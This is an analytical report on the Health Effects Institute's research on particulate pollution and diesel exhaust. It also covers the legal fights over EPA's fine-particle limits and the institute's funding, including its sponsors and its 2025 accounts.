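The researchers first estimated that an extra 10 µg/m³ of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) raised daily deaths in the 90 largest American cities by 0.41%. In 2002 they discovered a problem with their statistical software. To separate the effect of pollution from that of weather and season, the program fitted smooth curves by repeatedly refining an initial estimate until the improvements became small. The default stopping point was adequate for large effects, but the effect of pollution was so small that the program stopped before it reached the right answer.

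The estimate fell to 0.27% with a stricter stopping rule and to 0.21% with a different method of fitting the curves. Among 10,000 deaths, that means 27 or 21 extra deaths instead of 41. The association remained, but it was between a third and a half smaller. Other teams around the world had used the same software with the same settings, and many had to redo their work. The institute organised a review of the revised analyses and published it in 2003. The Six Cities and original cancer society studies used another method, so the error did not affect their results.

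The episode is good evidence about the institute's conduct. The mistake had exaggerated the harm, so correcting it helped the car makers' case and embarrassed the researchers and the institute that had paid them. The researchers found the mistake themselves and made it public. The Health Effects Institute also gave other researchers access to the study's database, which contained city totals and so raised fewer privacy problems. But neither the institute's reviewers nor the journals' had noticed the mistake before publication.

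### Does the harm continue in cleaner air?

The EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 15 to 12 µg/m³ in 2013. By then much of the country had far cleaner air than the cities in the original studies, and it was unclear whether the remaining particles still killed people. If particles did no harm below some level, there would be no health reason to set the limit lower than that.

The institute paid three teams to study the question in much larger populations than before. Francesca Dominici of Harvard led a study of about 68 million older people in the United States enrolled in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. Michael Brauer of the University of British Columbia led a study of about 8 million Canadians, and Bert Brunekreef of Utrecht University led one of more than 25 million Europeans. Brauer and Brunekreef had both sat on the panel that reviewed the 2000 reanalysis.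 This overlap shows how small the pool of experts is, but it doesn't make their later work suspect.

Dominici's team analysed its data in five ways, using both conventional methods and "causal" ones, which try to imitate an experiment by comparing people who are alike in everything recorded except their exposure. All five gave similar results. The risk of death rose by 6% to 8% for each extra 10 µg/m³, and the association was stronger below 12 µg/m³ than above it, according to *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects at Air Pollution Levels*, from RNRF, an American natural resources foundation.

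The Canadian estimate was similar, at about 8% per 10 µg/m³. The European team, which used steps of 5 µg/m³, found an increase of about 5% in the national records that covered most of its population, and about 13% in a smaller group of about 325,000 people for whom it had details such as smoking and weight. None of the three teams found a level below which the risk clearly disappeared.

A special panel reviewed all three studies for the institute and broadly accepted the findings, but it had reservations. Medicare's files do not record whether each person smoked, for instance, so the American team had to rely on indirect information. Causal methods cannot correct for this, because they can balance only measured factors. Estimates of exposure are also less reliable in places with clean air, which tend to have few monitors. The Canadian association weakened when the researchers allowed for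 ozone and related gases, which raised the old question about the mixture again.

A large sample does not solve any of these problems. A study of 68 million people can practically rule out chance, but if smokers tend to live in places with dirtier air, its estimate will be precise but biased. The stronger argument for the result is that three teams found an effect in countries with different health systems, habits and geography, and that the European estimate was higher, not lower, in the group with information on smoking.

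### The fight over "secret science"

Some critics rejected the reanalysis from the start. *The EPA's Secret Science*, a Fox News column, complained that the cancer society had used 70,000 volunteers rather than trained staff and had not verified participants' answers. It also noted that the data showed no difference in death rates between people who exercised heavily and those who did not exercise, which is hard to believe.

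The criticism of the data's quality is fair, but it does little to undermine the association. Careless answers mostly add noise, which tends to hide an association. They could create a false one if they kept the researchers from adjusting properly for, say, smoking, and smoking was more common in polluted cities. But the Six Cities team did its own interviews and tracked changes in smoking over the years, and its estimate was higher than the cancer society's.

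A more serious challenge came in 2017, when an epidemiologist with a long career at UCLA published a separate reanalysis of the cancer society cohort. The epidemiologist said it gave strong evidence that PM2.5 does not cause premature deaths in the United States, and said the 1995 paper contained serious errors. The reanalysis covered deaths only up to 1988. Pope's team found an effect using ten more years of deaths from the same cohort, so their study deserves more weight.

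Other opponents focused on access to the data. In 1998, while Krewski's team was at work, Congress directed that the public be able to request data from federally funded research under the freedom of information law. The government's rules for these requests exempted private medical information, so the law did not give the public access to the Six Cities files.

Republicans in the House of Representatives later wrote bills to stop EPA from basing rules on research whose data were not publicly available, which they called "secret science". The House passed versions in 2014, 2015 and 2017, but the Senate passed none. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* links the attacks on the Six Cities Study to its cost to owners of fossil-fuel power plants and to the researchers' refusal to release confidential records.

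EPA then tried something similar by itself. In January 2021, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration, it issued a rule that gave greater weight to studies whose data other researchers could obtain and check. A federal judge in Montana threw out the rule within a month.

Supporters of such rules are right that science depends on people being able to check it. They could also correctly say that the institute chose the only team given full access to the records, and that the original investigators kept control of those records afterwards. But people give researchers their medical histories because the researchers promise to keep them private. A strict rule limiting EPA to public data would force it to ignore many of the best long-term studies of human health, including two that had passed an unusually thorough outside check.

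The Health Effects Institute now encourages the investigators it funds to put their data in public archives where they can, and will consider paying for the archiving when a study is likely to support a regulatory decision. This should help with new studies, though it cannot make a health insurer's records public.

### From 12 to 9

EPA reviewed the limit again in 2020 and kept it at 12 µg/m³. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), which advises the agency on such limits, had criticized EPA's draft summary of the science. In its letter, CASAC (2019) said some members wanted every key conclusion to rest on explicit tests that others could in principle verify. The committee also asked EPA to reappoint its earlier panel of particle experts.

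The Biden administration replaced the committee's members in 2021 and reopened the question. EPA added newer studies to its scientific assessment in 2022, and in March 2024 it cut the annual limit from 12 to 9 µg/m³. Industry groups and a coalition of states sued.

The federal appeals court in Washington heard *Kentucky v. EPA*, the case over EPA's 2024 limit on fine particles, in December 2024. In November 2025, under the second Trump administration, EPA asked the court to strike down the agency's own limit. The court unanimously upheld it on 26 June 2026 (Vargas 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, a summary from Harvard's environmental law programme).

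EPA and the challengers made two main legal arguments. The first was that the Clean Air Act requires a "thorough review" of the science before any change to a limit, and that EPA had done only a partial one. The court held that this duty applies to the reviews EPA must complete every five years, not to an extra revision in between. The second argument was that EPA should have considered the cost of the new limit and whether states could meet it. The court replied that precedents, including a 2001 Supreme Court decision, forbid the agency to consider either.

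The court also rejected the challengers' argument that the evidence did not support a limit of 9. Judges in such cases ask whether an agency had enough evidence and explained itself adequately. An agency can pass that test and still be wrong, so the ruling did not settle the scientific question of whether particles kill.

In August the losing side asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule* (2026) announced a request from business groups and another from 25 states. In October several conservative organisations, including the Heartland Institute, filed a brief in support, according to *CFACT joins allies in urging Supreme Court to hear challenge* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a blog known for its scepticism about climate change.

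The states' request, the Office of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, puts two questions to the Supreme Court, one about the thorough review and one about costs. Neither is about whether fine particles cause deaths. This is only weak evidence that the argument has moved from the data to the policy, because the Court rarely takes cases to settle scientific facts and lawyers therefore have little reason to raise them. EPA's change of position is also weak evidence, since the agency could oppose the limit without disputing the Six Cities Study. Its separate decision in 2026 to change how it counts the health benefits of cleaner air bears instead on what power the institute's funders still have.

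The states also have practical complaints. They cite EPA's estimate that 44% of fine particles come from wildland fires, which a state can do little about. They point out that the national average had already fallen from 13.5 to 7.6 µg/m³ over two decades. They argue that lower limits rest on less certain evidence and cost more to meet.

The low-exposure studies weaken the claim about uncertainty, but they also make it harder to set a limit on scientific evidence alone. The law requires EPA to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". If the risk keeps falling as exposure approaches zero, no level above zero is perfectly safe, and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The new advisory committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. But according to Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, most members favoured a limit between 8 and 10,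 while a minority who had the same studies preferred one between 10 and 11.

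## What did it conclude about diesel exhaust and cancer?

In the 1970s, researchers found that extracts of diesel soot caused mutations in bacteria, which suggested that the soot might cause cancer. This concern helped lead to the institute's founding, according to *Critique of Health Effects Institute Special Report 19* (McClellan, 2016). Roger McClellan, who had studied diesel exhaust for more than forty years, wrote the critique as an adviser to a mining trade group.

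In 1999 an expert panel at the institute said that existing studies of workers could not yet show how much cancer diesel exhaust causes. In 2015 another of the institute's panels said that newer studies could, at least for older engines.

### Why the 1999 panel would not put a number on the risk

The Health Effects Institute's *Executive Summary* (1999) reported that most studies had found lung cancer rates 20% to 50% higher in workers exposed to diesel exhaust than in unexposed workers. Several government bodies had already judged the exhaust a probable human carcinogen. The institute asked its panel to determine whether the data could support a quantitative risk assessment, not to revisit that judgement.

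The seven experts, led by John Bailar of the University of Chicago, found exposure measurements for only two groups of workers, railway workers and truckers. Because lung cancer can take decades to develop, those measurements were made too late to capture the relevant exposure. Researchers had to use them to estimate earlier exposure, guessing at such things as when trucking companies had switched to diesel.

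Such guesses do little damage if the question is only whether diesel workers get more cancer than clerks, but they matter much more for a risk estimate. Suppose a career in a dirty job causes 150 extra deaths among 10,000 workers. If the workers breathed 50 µg/m³ of soot, that is three deaths per microgram. If they actually breathed 25, it is six, and a regulator who assumed 50 would underestimate the danger by half.

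The railway data had a worse problem. Two teams had drawn opposite conclusions from the study, which covered 55,407 workers and 1,694 lung cancers. Kenny Crump and colleagues found that risk fell as exposure rose, while California's state scientists found that risk increased with exposure. Dawson, Alexeeff and colleagues (1998) assessed the risk to the public for the state in *Health Risk Assessment for Diesel Exhaust*.

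Bailar's panel reexamined the data to find out why. Train crews had more lung cancer than clerks, as expected if diesel exhaust were harmful. But within each type of job, the workers who had stayed longest had the lowest relative risk. The evidence that more exhaust meant more cancer therefore depended entirely on comparing workers in different jobs, who might also differ in smoking or in exposure to other dusts. Healthy people also tend to stay in a job longer, which can make long service look protective. The panel could not tell which explanation was right, and recommended against using the railway data to estimate risks to the public.

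The panel viewed the trucking study more favourably. In that study, risk rose steadily with estimated exposure, and truckers breathed concentrations closer to those the public breathes. The researchers had measured elemental carbon, the sooty core of a diesel particle, which is more specific to diesel than total dust. But petrol engines also emit some elemental carbon, and drivers' exposures were hard to distinguish from background levels. The panel thought the study might become useful after more work.

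Neither verdict was surprising, because an earlier working group had reached much the same view of the worker studies in 1995, as the board recalls in the Health Effects Institute's *Diesel Emissions and Lung Cancer* (1999). The institute went on to fund feasibility studies for better research, and one of its later reports includes a feasibility study on the American trucking industry.

### The miners and the truckers

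Two US government bodies, the National Cancer Institute and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, were already working on a larger study of miners. They chose eight mines that produced limestone, salt, potash or trona (an ore used to make soda ash). According to *Evaluation of an exposure assessment used in epidemiological studies of diesel exhaust*, they wanted mines where diesel engines were almost the only source of air pollution, without the coal dust or radon found in other mines. Diesel particle levels in some such mines were perhaps ten times those in the earlier studies of railway workers and truckers.

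The researchers followed 12,315 workers to the end of 1997, by which time about 200 had died of lung cancer. The workers' overall death rate from lung cancer was about 1.26 times the expected rate. Unexpectedly, the ratio was higher for surface workers (1.33) than for those who had worked underground (1.21), according to Gamble, Nicolich and Boffetta's *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust* (2012). The pattern became clearer when the researchers accounted for how much exhaust each person had breathed.

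They also ran a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who do not. For each of 198 miners who had died of lung cancer, they chose up to four others from the same mine who were born within five years of him and were alive when he died. They interviewed the miners or their relatives to get smoking histories. After adjusting for smoking, the researchers found that lung cancer risk rose with estimated exposure to soot.

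The team had to do a lot of reconstruction to make those estimates, because it had taken nearly all of its soot measurements in the mines between 1998 and 2001, after the follow-up ended. For earlier years, it used carbon monoxide, which is also in diesel exhaust, to estimate soot levels. But carbon monoxide readings began only in 1976, and 47% of them were too low for the instruments to detect. For years without readings, the team relied on the horsepower of the diesel machines and the amount of fresh air the fans supplied.

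It then scaled the recent soot measurements like this:

past soot = recent soot × (past carbon monoxide ÷ recent carbon monoxide)^β

The exponent β sets how much estimated soot changes when carbon monoxide changes. The original team's measurements suggested 0.58, but its main analysis used 1. Crump, Van Landingham and colleagues preferred 0.3 in *Reanalysis of the DEMS Nested Case-Control Study of Lung Cancer*. If carbon monoxide had once been four times its recent level, past soot would have been 4 times its recent level with an exponent of 1, 2.2 times with 0.58 and 1.5 times with 0.3. The original team later published results using 0.58 as well.

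The other new study covered 31,135 trucking workers employed in 1985, of whom 779 had died of lung cancer by the end of 2000. Walker's slides for the institute, *Report of the HEI Diesel Epidemiology Panel (Part II)*, show that it was bigger but had no individual smoking histories. McClellan calls its association between soot and lung cancer weak, and notes that it appeared only when the researchers left out mechanics.

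Lawsuits by mining companies and intervention from Congress delayed publication of the miners' study for years, according to Mirer, a professor of public health at the City University of New York. After the results came out, a trade association of engine makers obtained the exposure records through a freedom of information request. It also led a group of companies that paid Crump and others to reanalyse the study, but the government allowed access to the miners' individual records only under tight controls.

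### The 2012 classification

In June 2012 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, moved diesel exhaust from "probably carcinogenic" to "carcinogenic to humans". The miners' and truckers' studies were its main new evidence. Mirer thought that the thirty or so earlier studies should have been enough, even if the miners' study had found nothing.

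IARC's categories are based on how sure its experts are that something can cause cancer, not on how many cancers it causes, so the question the 1999 panel had left open remained unanswered.

In 2014, a group of scientists, including three who had served on IARC's panel, combined the miners' study with two studies of truckers to estimate the risk. They estimated up to 689 extra lung cancer deaths among every 10,000 heavily exposed workers, and 21 among every 10,000 people breathing the levels common near American highways, according to a report reposted by the Moving Forward Network. Mirer adds that they attributed about 6% of American lung cancer deaths to diesel exhaust. Morfeld and Spallek re-examined the estimate in *Diesel engine exhaust and lung cancer risks* (2015). Their listed affiliations included EUGT, the German car makers' research group behind the diesel tests on monkeys.

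### The 2015 panel says yes, with conditions

The institute's government and industry sponsors had both asked it to look again, according to DieselNet's *HEI to launch new diesel epidemiology project* (2012). Daniel Krewski, who had led the reanalysis of the Six Cities and cancer society studies, chaired the new nine-member panel. Its members included Charles Poole, who had served on the 1999 panel, and Susan Woskie, who had helped measure the railway workers' exposures.

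The panel heard from the original researchers and from Crump's side at a public workshop in March 2014. It also ran its own analyses of the miners' data at a secure facility in Ottawa, checking the main results and the effects of smoking and radon.

The panel concluded that both studies were well designed and that their data could support quantitative risk assessments of exhaust from older engines. It did not calculate a risk itself. Greenbaum (2016), in *Diesel Update*, lists the conditions for using the data: users should work out how far, and in which direction, errors in the exposure estimates could shift the result, and they should try several ways of projecting the risk, testing each as strictly as the original.

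It also cautioned that the workers had breathed exhaust from engines built before 2000, which emit far more particles than newer ones. EPA's *HEI report on exposure to diesel exhaust* (2015) described the studies as robust enough to calculate risks from exposure "in the environment". The institute's own summary, *Diesel Emissions and Lung Cancer*, is more cautious about applying the workers' results to the levels that the public breathes today.

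The panel's conclusion is decent evidence of the institute's independence. Engine makers provided half the institute's core funding and had paid for analyses that cast doubt on the miners' study, yet the panel still found the study usable.

### McClellan's case that the panel was too accepting

McClellan thought even this qualified approval went too far. He objected mainly to the use of carbon monoxide to estimate soot. Crump's team had also estimated soot from horsepower and ventilation alone, an approach similar to one suggested in an appendix to the panel's own report. With these estimates, the rise in cancer risk for each unit of soot was about a fifth of the original figure and no longer statistically significant. After an adjustment for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, it was about a twelfth.

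McClellan also pointed out that workers in the single limestone mine strongly influenced the overall result. The smoking data looked odd too. Among surface workers who currently smoked one to two packs a day, the odds of lung cancer were about 13 times those of the comparison group, but among current smokers of the same amount who had worked underground, they were only 4.5 times as high. Smoking should not be three times as dangerous above ground, so some of the smoking histories may be wrong, or the groups may differ in some other way.

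These problems are real, but the reanalyses also have weaknesses. Without the radon adjustment, eight of the nine sets of exposure estimates that Crump and colleagues tried in 2015 still showed a link between diesel and lung cancer. The original researchers had picked the mines partly because they expected little radon. Time underground also raises a miner's exposure to both radon and exhaust, so adjusting for one may remove some of the real effect of the other. The analysis of men who had worked only underground included 58 lung cancer deaths, few enough that it could easily miss a real effect.

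McClellan himself observed that higher soot estimates produce a lower risk per unit of soot, because the number of deaths stays the same. The new estimates were generally higher. That doesn't make them wrong, but it means part of the disagreement is about how much soot there was, not whether it caused cancer.

McClellan calls the industry-funded analysts "independent", but he was a co-author of the 2015 reanalysis. He also reports that a member of the institute's panel admitted giving the industry-funded work secondary attention because of its funding. If so, the panellist applied a test that the institute's own studies would also fail. The better test was whether the analyses were sound, which the panel had the data to check.

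The dispute has continued. Möhner (2018) argues in *The Diesel Exhaust in Miners Study provides no evidence for an increase* that the miners' years of birth distorted the result, because they were linked to both smoking and exhaust exposure. Relatives also supplied many of the smoking histories, in some cases up to 50 years after a miner's death. In *Diesel Exhaust Exposure and Cause-Specific Mortality*, however, Koutros, Graubard and colleagues (2023) treat lung cancer as the one effect of diesel exhaust that researchers already understand well. They extended the follow-up to 2015, which more than doubled the number of deaths recorded, to 4,887.

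Some in the mining industry were willing to use the numbers. The mining company BHP Billiton and the occupational health institute IOM drew up their own curve of risk against exposure from the miners' study and two studies of truckers. Even McClellan thought the results, though uncertain, supported efforts to reduce workers' exposure to exhaust from old engines.

### Testing the new engines

In 2001 EPA adopted much stricter emission limits for heavy diesel engines. From 2007 new engines could emit only a tenth as much particle mass as before, and tighter limits on nitrogen oxides followed in 2010. The Advanced Collaborative Emissions Study tested whether the new engines met the limits and whether their exhaust was still harmful. *Advanced Collaborative Emission Study (ACES)* (Sunshine, 2015) lists the study's funders as EPA, the US Department of Energy, California's air regulator, the engine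 makers' association and the American Petroleum Institute.

Engineers at a Texas laboratory tested four 2007 engines, from Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel and Volvo, and later three built to the 2010 standards. Costantini, Khalek and colleagues (2016), in *The Advanced Collaborative Emissions Study (ACES)*, report that the 2007 engines emitted 86% less particle mass than the new limit allowed, and the later ones 92% less. However, the devices that removed soot from the 2007 engines also raised emissions of nitrogen dioxide, an irritant gas, by 33% compared with a 2004 engine. The 2010 engines cut nitrogen dioxide by 94%.

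Researchers in New Mexico then exposed rats to exhaust from a 2007 engine for 16 hours a day, five days a week, for up to 28 months (males) or 30 months (females). Three groups breathed different concentrations of exhaust and a fourth breathed clean air. Each group had 140 males and 140 females. The researchers killed some rats early to check their progress, leaving 200 per group for the lifetime cancer test.

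None of the rats developed tumours or precancerous changes in the lungs, and the exhaust did not increase tumours elsewhere. At the highest exposure, the researchers saw mild thickening and scarring deep in the lungs, much like the damage nitrogen dioxide causes by itself. The researchers found no increase in genetic damage in blood or lung cells. In earlier studies, rats breathing exhaust from older engines had developed lung tumours.

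### Could the rat study have found cancer?

Mirer accepted that the rats had no lung cancer but argued that the study had "virtually no chance" of finding any. The new exhaust contained so little soot that the researchers set the doses by nitrogen dioxide instead. At the highest dose, Costantini and colleagues put the engine particles entering the chamber at about 8 µg/m³ in one place and 12 in another. Mirer used a figure of 5. The rats in an older study that did find lung cancer had breathed 3,500 µg/m³. The new study's chambers were so clean that more than half of the particle mass in them came from the rats, for instance their dander and food.

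A power calculation, which gives the chance that a study will detect an effect of a certain size, shows how much this matters. Suppose 200 rats breathe exhaust, 200 breathe clean air, and no rat gets lung tumours without exhaust. If five rats have tumours, the chance that all five are in the exhaust group by luck is about ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 3%. With four it is about 6%, which is above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance, so the study needed at least five tumours to show a significant effect.

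| Share of rats in which exhaust causes a tumour | Expected tumours in 200 rats | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% | about 2 in a million |
| 1% | 2 | 87% | 5% |
| 3% | 6 | nearly 100% | 72% |
| 5% | 10 | nearly 100% | 97% |

The study needed a true tumour rate of about 3.3% to have a four-in-five chance of success. A generous estimate for such a low dose starts from the assumptions that 30% of rats would get tumours at the old dose of 3,500 µg/m³, or 60 in 200, and that risk rises in proportion to the amount breathed. The new dose was at most about 12 µg/m³, though the rats breathed it for 80 hours a week, compared with 35 in a typical older study. The expected number of tumours in 200 rats is then 60 × (12 ÷ 3,500) × (80 ÷ 35), or about 0.5.

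With that expectation, the chance of seeing five or more is roughly 1 in 8,000. The new particles would have had to be about 14 times as potent as the old ones to give the study a good chance. If only 5% of rats got tumours at the old dose and Mirer's figure of 5 µg/m³ is right, the new particles would have had to be about 200 times as potent. Mirer's estimate was "hundreds of times".

Greenbaum defended the design as more rigorous than the US government's standard cancer tests because it used longer exposures and twice as many animals. The National Toxicology Program's *Tumor Incidence for Selected Control Animal Groups* (2016) does list groups of about 50 male rats, half the number in this study. Doubling the number of animals roughly halves the smallest tumour rate a study can detect, but these rats breathed air with about 300 times fewer engine particles than the air in the older study.

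The institute's own research gave another reason to expect no tumours. In the late 1980s the institute had found that plain carbon dust caused tumours in rats about as readily as diesel soot did, probably because heavy doses overwhelmed the lungs' ability to clear particles. A concentration as low as 12 µg/m³ could hardly do that, so if overload is the cause, the rats would stay free of tumours whether or not the soot was dangerous to people.

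A better defence is that the study tested exhaust as it leaves a modern engine, and the new technology was meant to remove soot. By McClellan's figures, exhaust from a 1980s engine diluted 25 times would have contained roughly 2,800 µg/m³ of particles, while the new exhaust at the same dilution had about 12. The researchers could not make it much stronger without overheating the chambers. The study is good evidence that a new truck's exhaust is much less dangerous to rats than an old truck's, but it cannot show that the remaining particles are safe gram for gram.

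The institute's publicity blurred this distinction. Its *Executive Summary. The Advanced Collaborative Emissions Study (ACES)* (2015) announced "the absence of any significant health effects (especially cancer)". An earlier Health Effects Institute presentation, *Advanced Collaborative Emissions Study*, described "enhanced public acceptance and use" as an expected benefit of the lower emissions, which sounds more like an engine maker's hope than a research body's. Sunshine, speaking for the institute in 2015, was more careful and warned that results in rats might not apply to people.

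Industry repeated the stronger version. An article in Fuels Market News quoted the claim that the study "confirms" new engines do not increase the risk of lung cancer. When the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) asked for evidence on diesel exhaust, a commenter sent it the institute's summary of the rat study. MSHA's *Request for Information* (2017) quotes the phrase about health effects, then moves directly to the complaint that the 2015 panel's report was flawed.

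### Did the early caution delay regulation?

Uncertainty about how much cancer diesel caused did not stop EPA from adopting the biggest federal rule, its 2001 limits for new trucks. EPA had no official estimate when it adopted them, and it declined to calculate one in its assessment the following year. Mirer thought the engine limits depended on what manufacturers could achieve and had no clear link to health data. The 1999 panel had acknowledged that regulators would have to act despite the uncertainty.

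California took the other route and used the railway data that the panel had rejected. McClellan says the resulting risk estimate became a basis for the state's "early and stringent" diesel rules. A government could therefore regulate with or without a risk estimate, and it's hard to argue that the panel held either government back much.

The caution may have done more harm in workplaces, where an emissions limit for new trucks doesn't protect a miner working beside a twenty-year-old loader. To limit exhaust in the air workers breathe, a regulator usually wants to know the risk at different concentrations. Even there the record is mixed. Crump and colleagues list the mine safety regulator among the agencies that found the human data too weak for a risk estimate, but Mirer says that its 2001 rule for underground mines incorporated one by government scientists. Neither blames the institute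 for a delay. The delay to the miners' study is better documented, and Mirer attributes it to lawsuits and Congress.

The panel was right to be cautious about the railway data, because two competent teams could not agree on whether more exposure meant more cancer or less, and a precise figure would have hidden that disagreement. Its caution about the trucking study is harder to judge, since the 2014 estimate used the same data that the panel had wanted to see improved. The panel could have published a rough range and stated its doubts, which might have been more useful to a regulator than no estimate.

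By the time the second panel said yes, exhaust from older diesel engines was becoming less common. Greenbaum reported in 2016 that about 40% of American diesel trucks had engines from 2007 or later. The change was slower off the road because EPA had certified many new engines for construction and other machinery without particle filters, as DieselNet noted.

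## What power do the funders still have?

Engine makers could not stop the institute's 2015 panel from accepting the miners' study, but sponsors are free to withdraw their funding. They renew it every five years, along with the research plan, and Greenbaum called this renewal a chance to "refresh, and refocus" the work. Without interfering with any findings, a sponsor can then pay less, ask for research on other subjects or leave.

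The institute's staff know years ahead when a renewal is due, and they might avoid annoying a sponsor just before one is due. The diesel report came out in a renewal year, which is some evidence against this.

EPA could hurt the Health Effects Institute much more by withdrawing its money than any one company could. The institute named 19 makers of vehicles and engines as sponsors in 2025. An apparently older list, *HEI Sponsors*, has 24, including Caterpillar, John Deere, Kia, Mazda and the truck maker PACCAR. If those five have left, the institute has carried on without them. It could hardly carry on without EPA, which supplied 56% of its income in the year to June 2025.

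A sponsor can also weaken the institute by not raising its payment as prices rise. Guston and colleagues report that government and industry each paid about $3 million a year throughout the institute's first twenty years. American prices roughly doubled over that period, so by the end the same money bought about half as much research.

### Good research, but on which questions?

In 1986 Congress asked its audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), whether the institute was worth the money. GAO counted 49 projects, four of them complete, with an estimated cost of $15 million. EPA and industry officials thought the work credible and objective, and GAO found no reason to stop the funding.

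EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current regulatory and policy questions. EPA got $2 of research for each federal dollar, but if the 44% also holds by cost, only about 88 cents of that was highly relevant. Not all research from EPA's own laboratories would have been highly relevant either, and their results would not have persuaded the car makers. GAO suggested more open dialogue between EPA and the institute so that they could agree on more of the projects.

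The rating also favours studies of whatever a regulator is working on that year. A study takes several years, and a good one may start before anyone at the agency needs the answer.

The National Academy's 1993 review made a similar complaint about relevance. According to Keating, it recommended closer relations with sponsors, less insistence on equal shares, a strategic plan, a wider range of subjects and money from outside the car industry.

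Some of this advice conflicts. Having more sponsors would make the institute less dependent on each one, but closer relations would give each one more chance to steer the agenda. Dropping the equal split would let the institute accept money when only one side was willing to pay, but it would also remove the simplest proof that neither side controlled it.

The institute took much of the advice. It enlarged its board, began to study pollution from sources other than vehicles, and took on reanalyses of existing data. One of these, the reanalysis of the Six Cities and cancer society studies, is probably the most useful thing it has done. EPA and industry both wanted it, and the institute delivered it while they were still fighting over the limit. Listening to sponsors can improve the choice of research questions.

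### Where the money came from in 2025

The institute's income hardly changed between the last two years of published accounts, but its make-up did.

| Income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Other industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
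| Other non-federal grants and contracts | $0.9 million | $0.5 million |
| Other income | $0.1 million | $0.2 million |
| Total | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |

The accounts do not show exactly how much the car makers give to the air programme, because they do not break down "other industry contributions". The car makers now appear to pay more than twice as much as EPA, but some of that money may come from other companies. The institute also thanks ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, without listing amounts.

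Core funding could have been equal in 2025 only if about $3 million of the $5.3 million came from outside the car industry or went to special projects. In 2024, about $1 million would have been enough. Such money is unlikely to have tripled while the car makers' core payments halved and the total stayed almost the same. Government and industry therefore probably did not contribute equally to core funding in 2025, though their contributions may still even out over a full five-year cycle.

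The most likely reason for the drop in EPA's grants is that a five-year grant was running out. The next began on 1 September 2025, two months after the accounts closed. An institute usually records a grant of this kind as income when it does the work, so little may have been left to record in the final year. The balance sheet fits this explanation, since the institute had $6.4 million of unbilled grant costs in June 2024 and none a year later.

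Something similar may have happened at the previous renewal. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Health Effects Institute* show total revenue of $12.5 million in the year to June 2019, $9.6 million in the year to June 2020, when the earlier EPA grant ended, and $12.5 million again the year after. But the filings don't separate EPA's money from the rest, the pandemic began in the year revenue fell, and there was no similar dip around the 2015 renewal. The second half of the 2025 accounting year fell under a new administration, which could have slowed payments for reasons unrelated to the renewal.

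The institute's net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) fell from $11.0 million in June 2022 to $5.9 million in June 2025, but the fall is less serious than it looks. In the final year, the whole decline was in money that donors had restricted to particular uses, while unrestricted assets rose slightly, to $2.1 million. The institute's finances were weaker in June 2015, when it owed about $300,000 more than it owned.

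Still, $2.1 million would cover only about seven weeks of spending at the 2025 rate. An institute with so little uncommitted money cannot hold out for long against a sponsor that wants different terms.

### A smaller grant from EPA

EPA awarded the institute $15 million for September 2025 to August 2030, according to the federal award record republished by HigherGov, a commercial database. EPA had given $25 million for 2015 to 2020. The annual rate has therefore fallen from $5 million to $3 million, a 40% cut before inflation that the end of a grant does not explain. EPA could add money later, but the record shows no commitment beyond the $15 million.

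According to Keating, each side also paid $3 million a year at the start, though the match is a coincidence. Prices have more than tripled since the early 1980s, so that amount now buys less than a third as much.

The terms of the award do not change the roles of the board and the two committees. The institute expects to issue one request for applications a year, each leading to four to eight studies.

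A smaller budget should mean fewer studies rather than less careful ones. In the year to June 2025 the institute spent $4.8 million on the air programme's studies themselves, about $320,000 on managing them and about $400,000 on reviewing them. Cutting the reviews would save little and would remove the main reason to believe the institute's findings.

EPA filed the award under three of its current goals: clean air, land and water; "energy dominance"; and American car jobs. This may be a formality, since the work described concerns pollution and health and includes no commitments on jobs. The change in funding office may matter more. Keating, EPA's contact for the 2015 grant, worked in the agency's research office, but the new money comes from the Office of Air and Radiation, which writes the air rules. Officials there have more use for timely findings and more reason to be bothered by inconvenient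 ones.

### Oil and gas money

The institute's newest large programme, HEI Energy, studies what people living near oil and gas wells breathe, drink and hear. Government agencies, the oil and gas industry and foundations fund it jointly, according to its *Our mission*. It has the same two-committee structure as the institute and puts the same limits on sponsors.

Its first research reports, published in 2025, include two findings that an oil company would not have paid for if it had been choosing the results. Meredith Franklin's team, working in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado, found that oil and gas activity was the dominant source of air pollution around the sites it studied. In Pennsylvania, Jennifer Baka and colleagues linked leaks and spills to small increases in barium and strontium in the water in some areas. A driller could cite a third finding as proof that existing rules work. Jeffrey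 Collett's team measured air and noise around wells in Colorado, and their results suggest that the state's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps to limit harmful exposure.

The programme has so far concentrated on exposure and has not counted illnesses. Starting with exposure might suit a sponsor worried about lawsuits, because a study of benzene in the air does not show that anyone got cancer. But it is also sound science, as the 1999 diesel panel's trouble with missing exposure data showed. More exposure studies followed in 2026, including one that models which water wells are vulnerable to spills (Health Effects Institute, *HEI Energy Publishes Two Investigator Reports*, 2026).

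Oil companies may have less influence over the programme than their place among the sponsors suggests. EPA's energy contracts brought in about $7.5 million over the two years to June 2025, and a calculation from the totals in the accounts puts the programme's research spending at about the same amount. EPA therefore seems to have paid most of the cost, though some of its money presumably went on administration and companies may have contributed in earlier years.

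In 2025 about 70% of EPA's money for the institute went to energy, up from 36% the year before. Part of the shift must be due to timing, because the energy studies were finishing as the air grant ran down. But single-subject contracts are less useful to an independent body than a general grant, because its committees cannot move the money to a question they think more important.

### When the regulator stops counting the benefits

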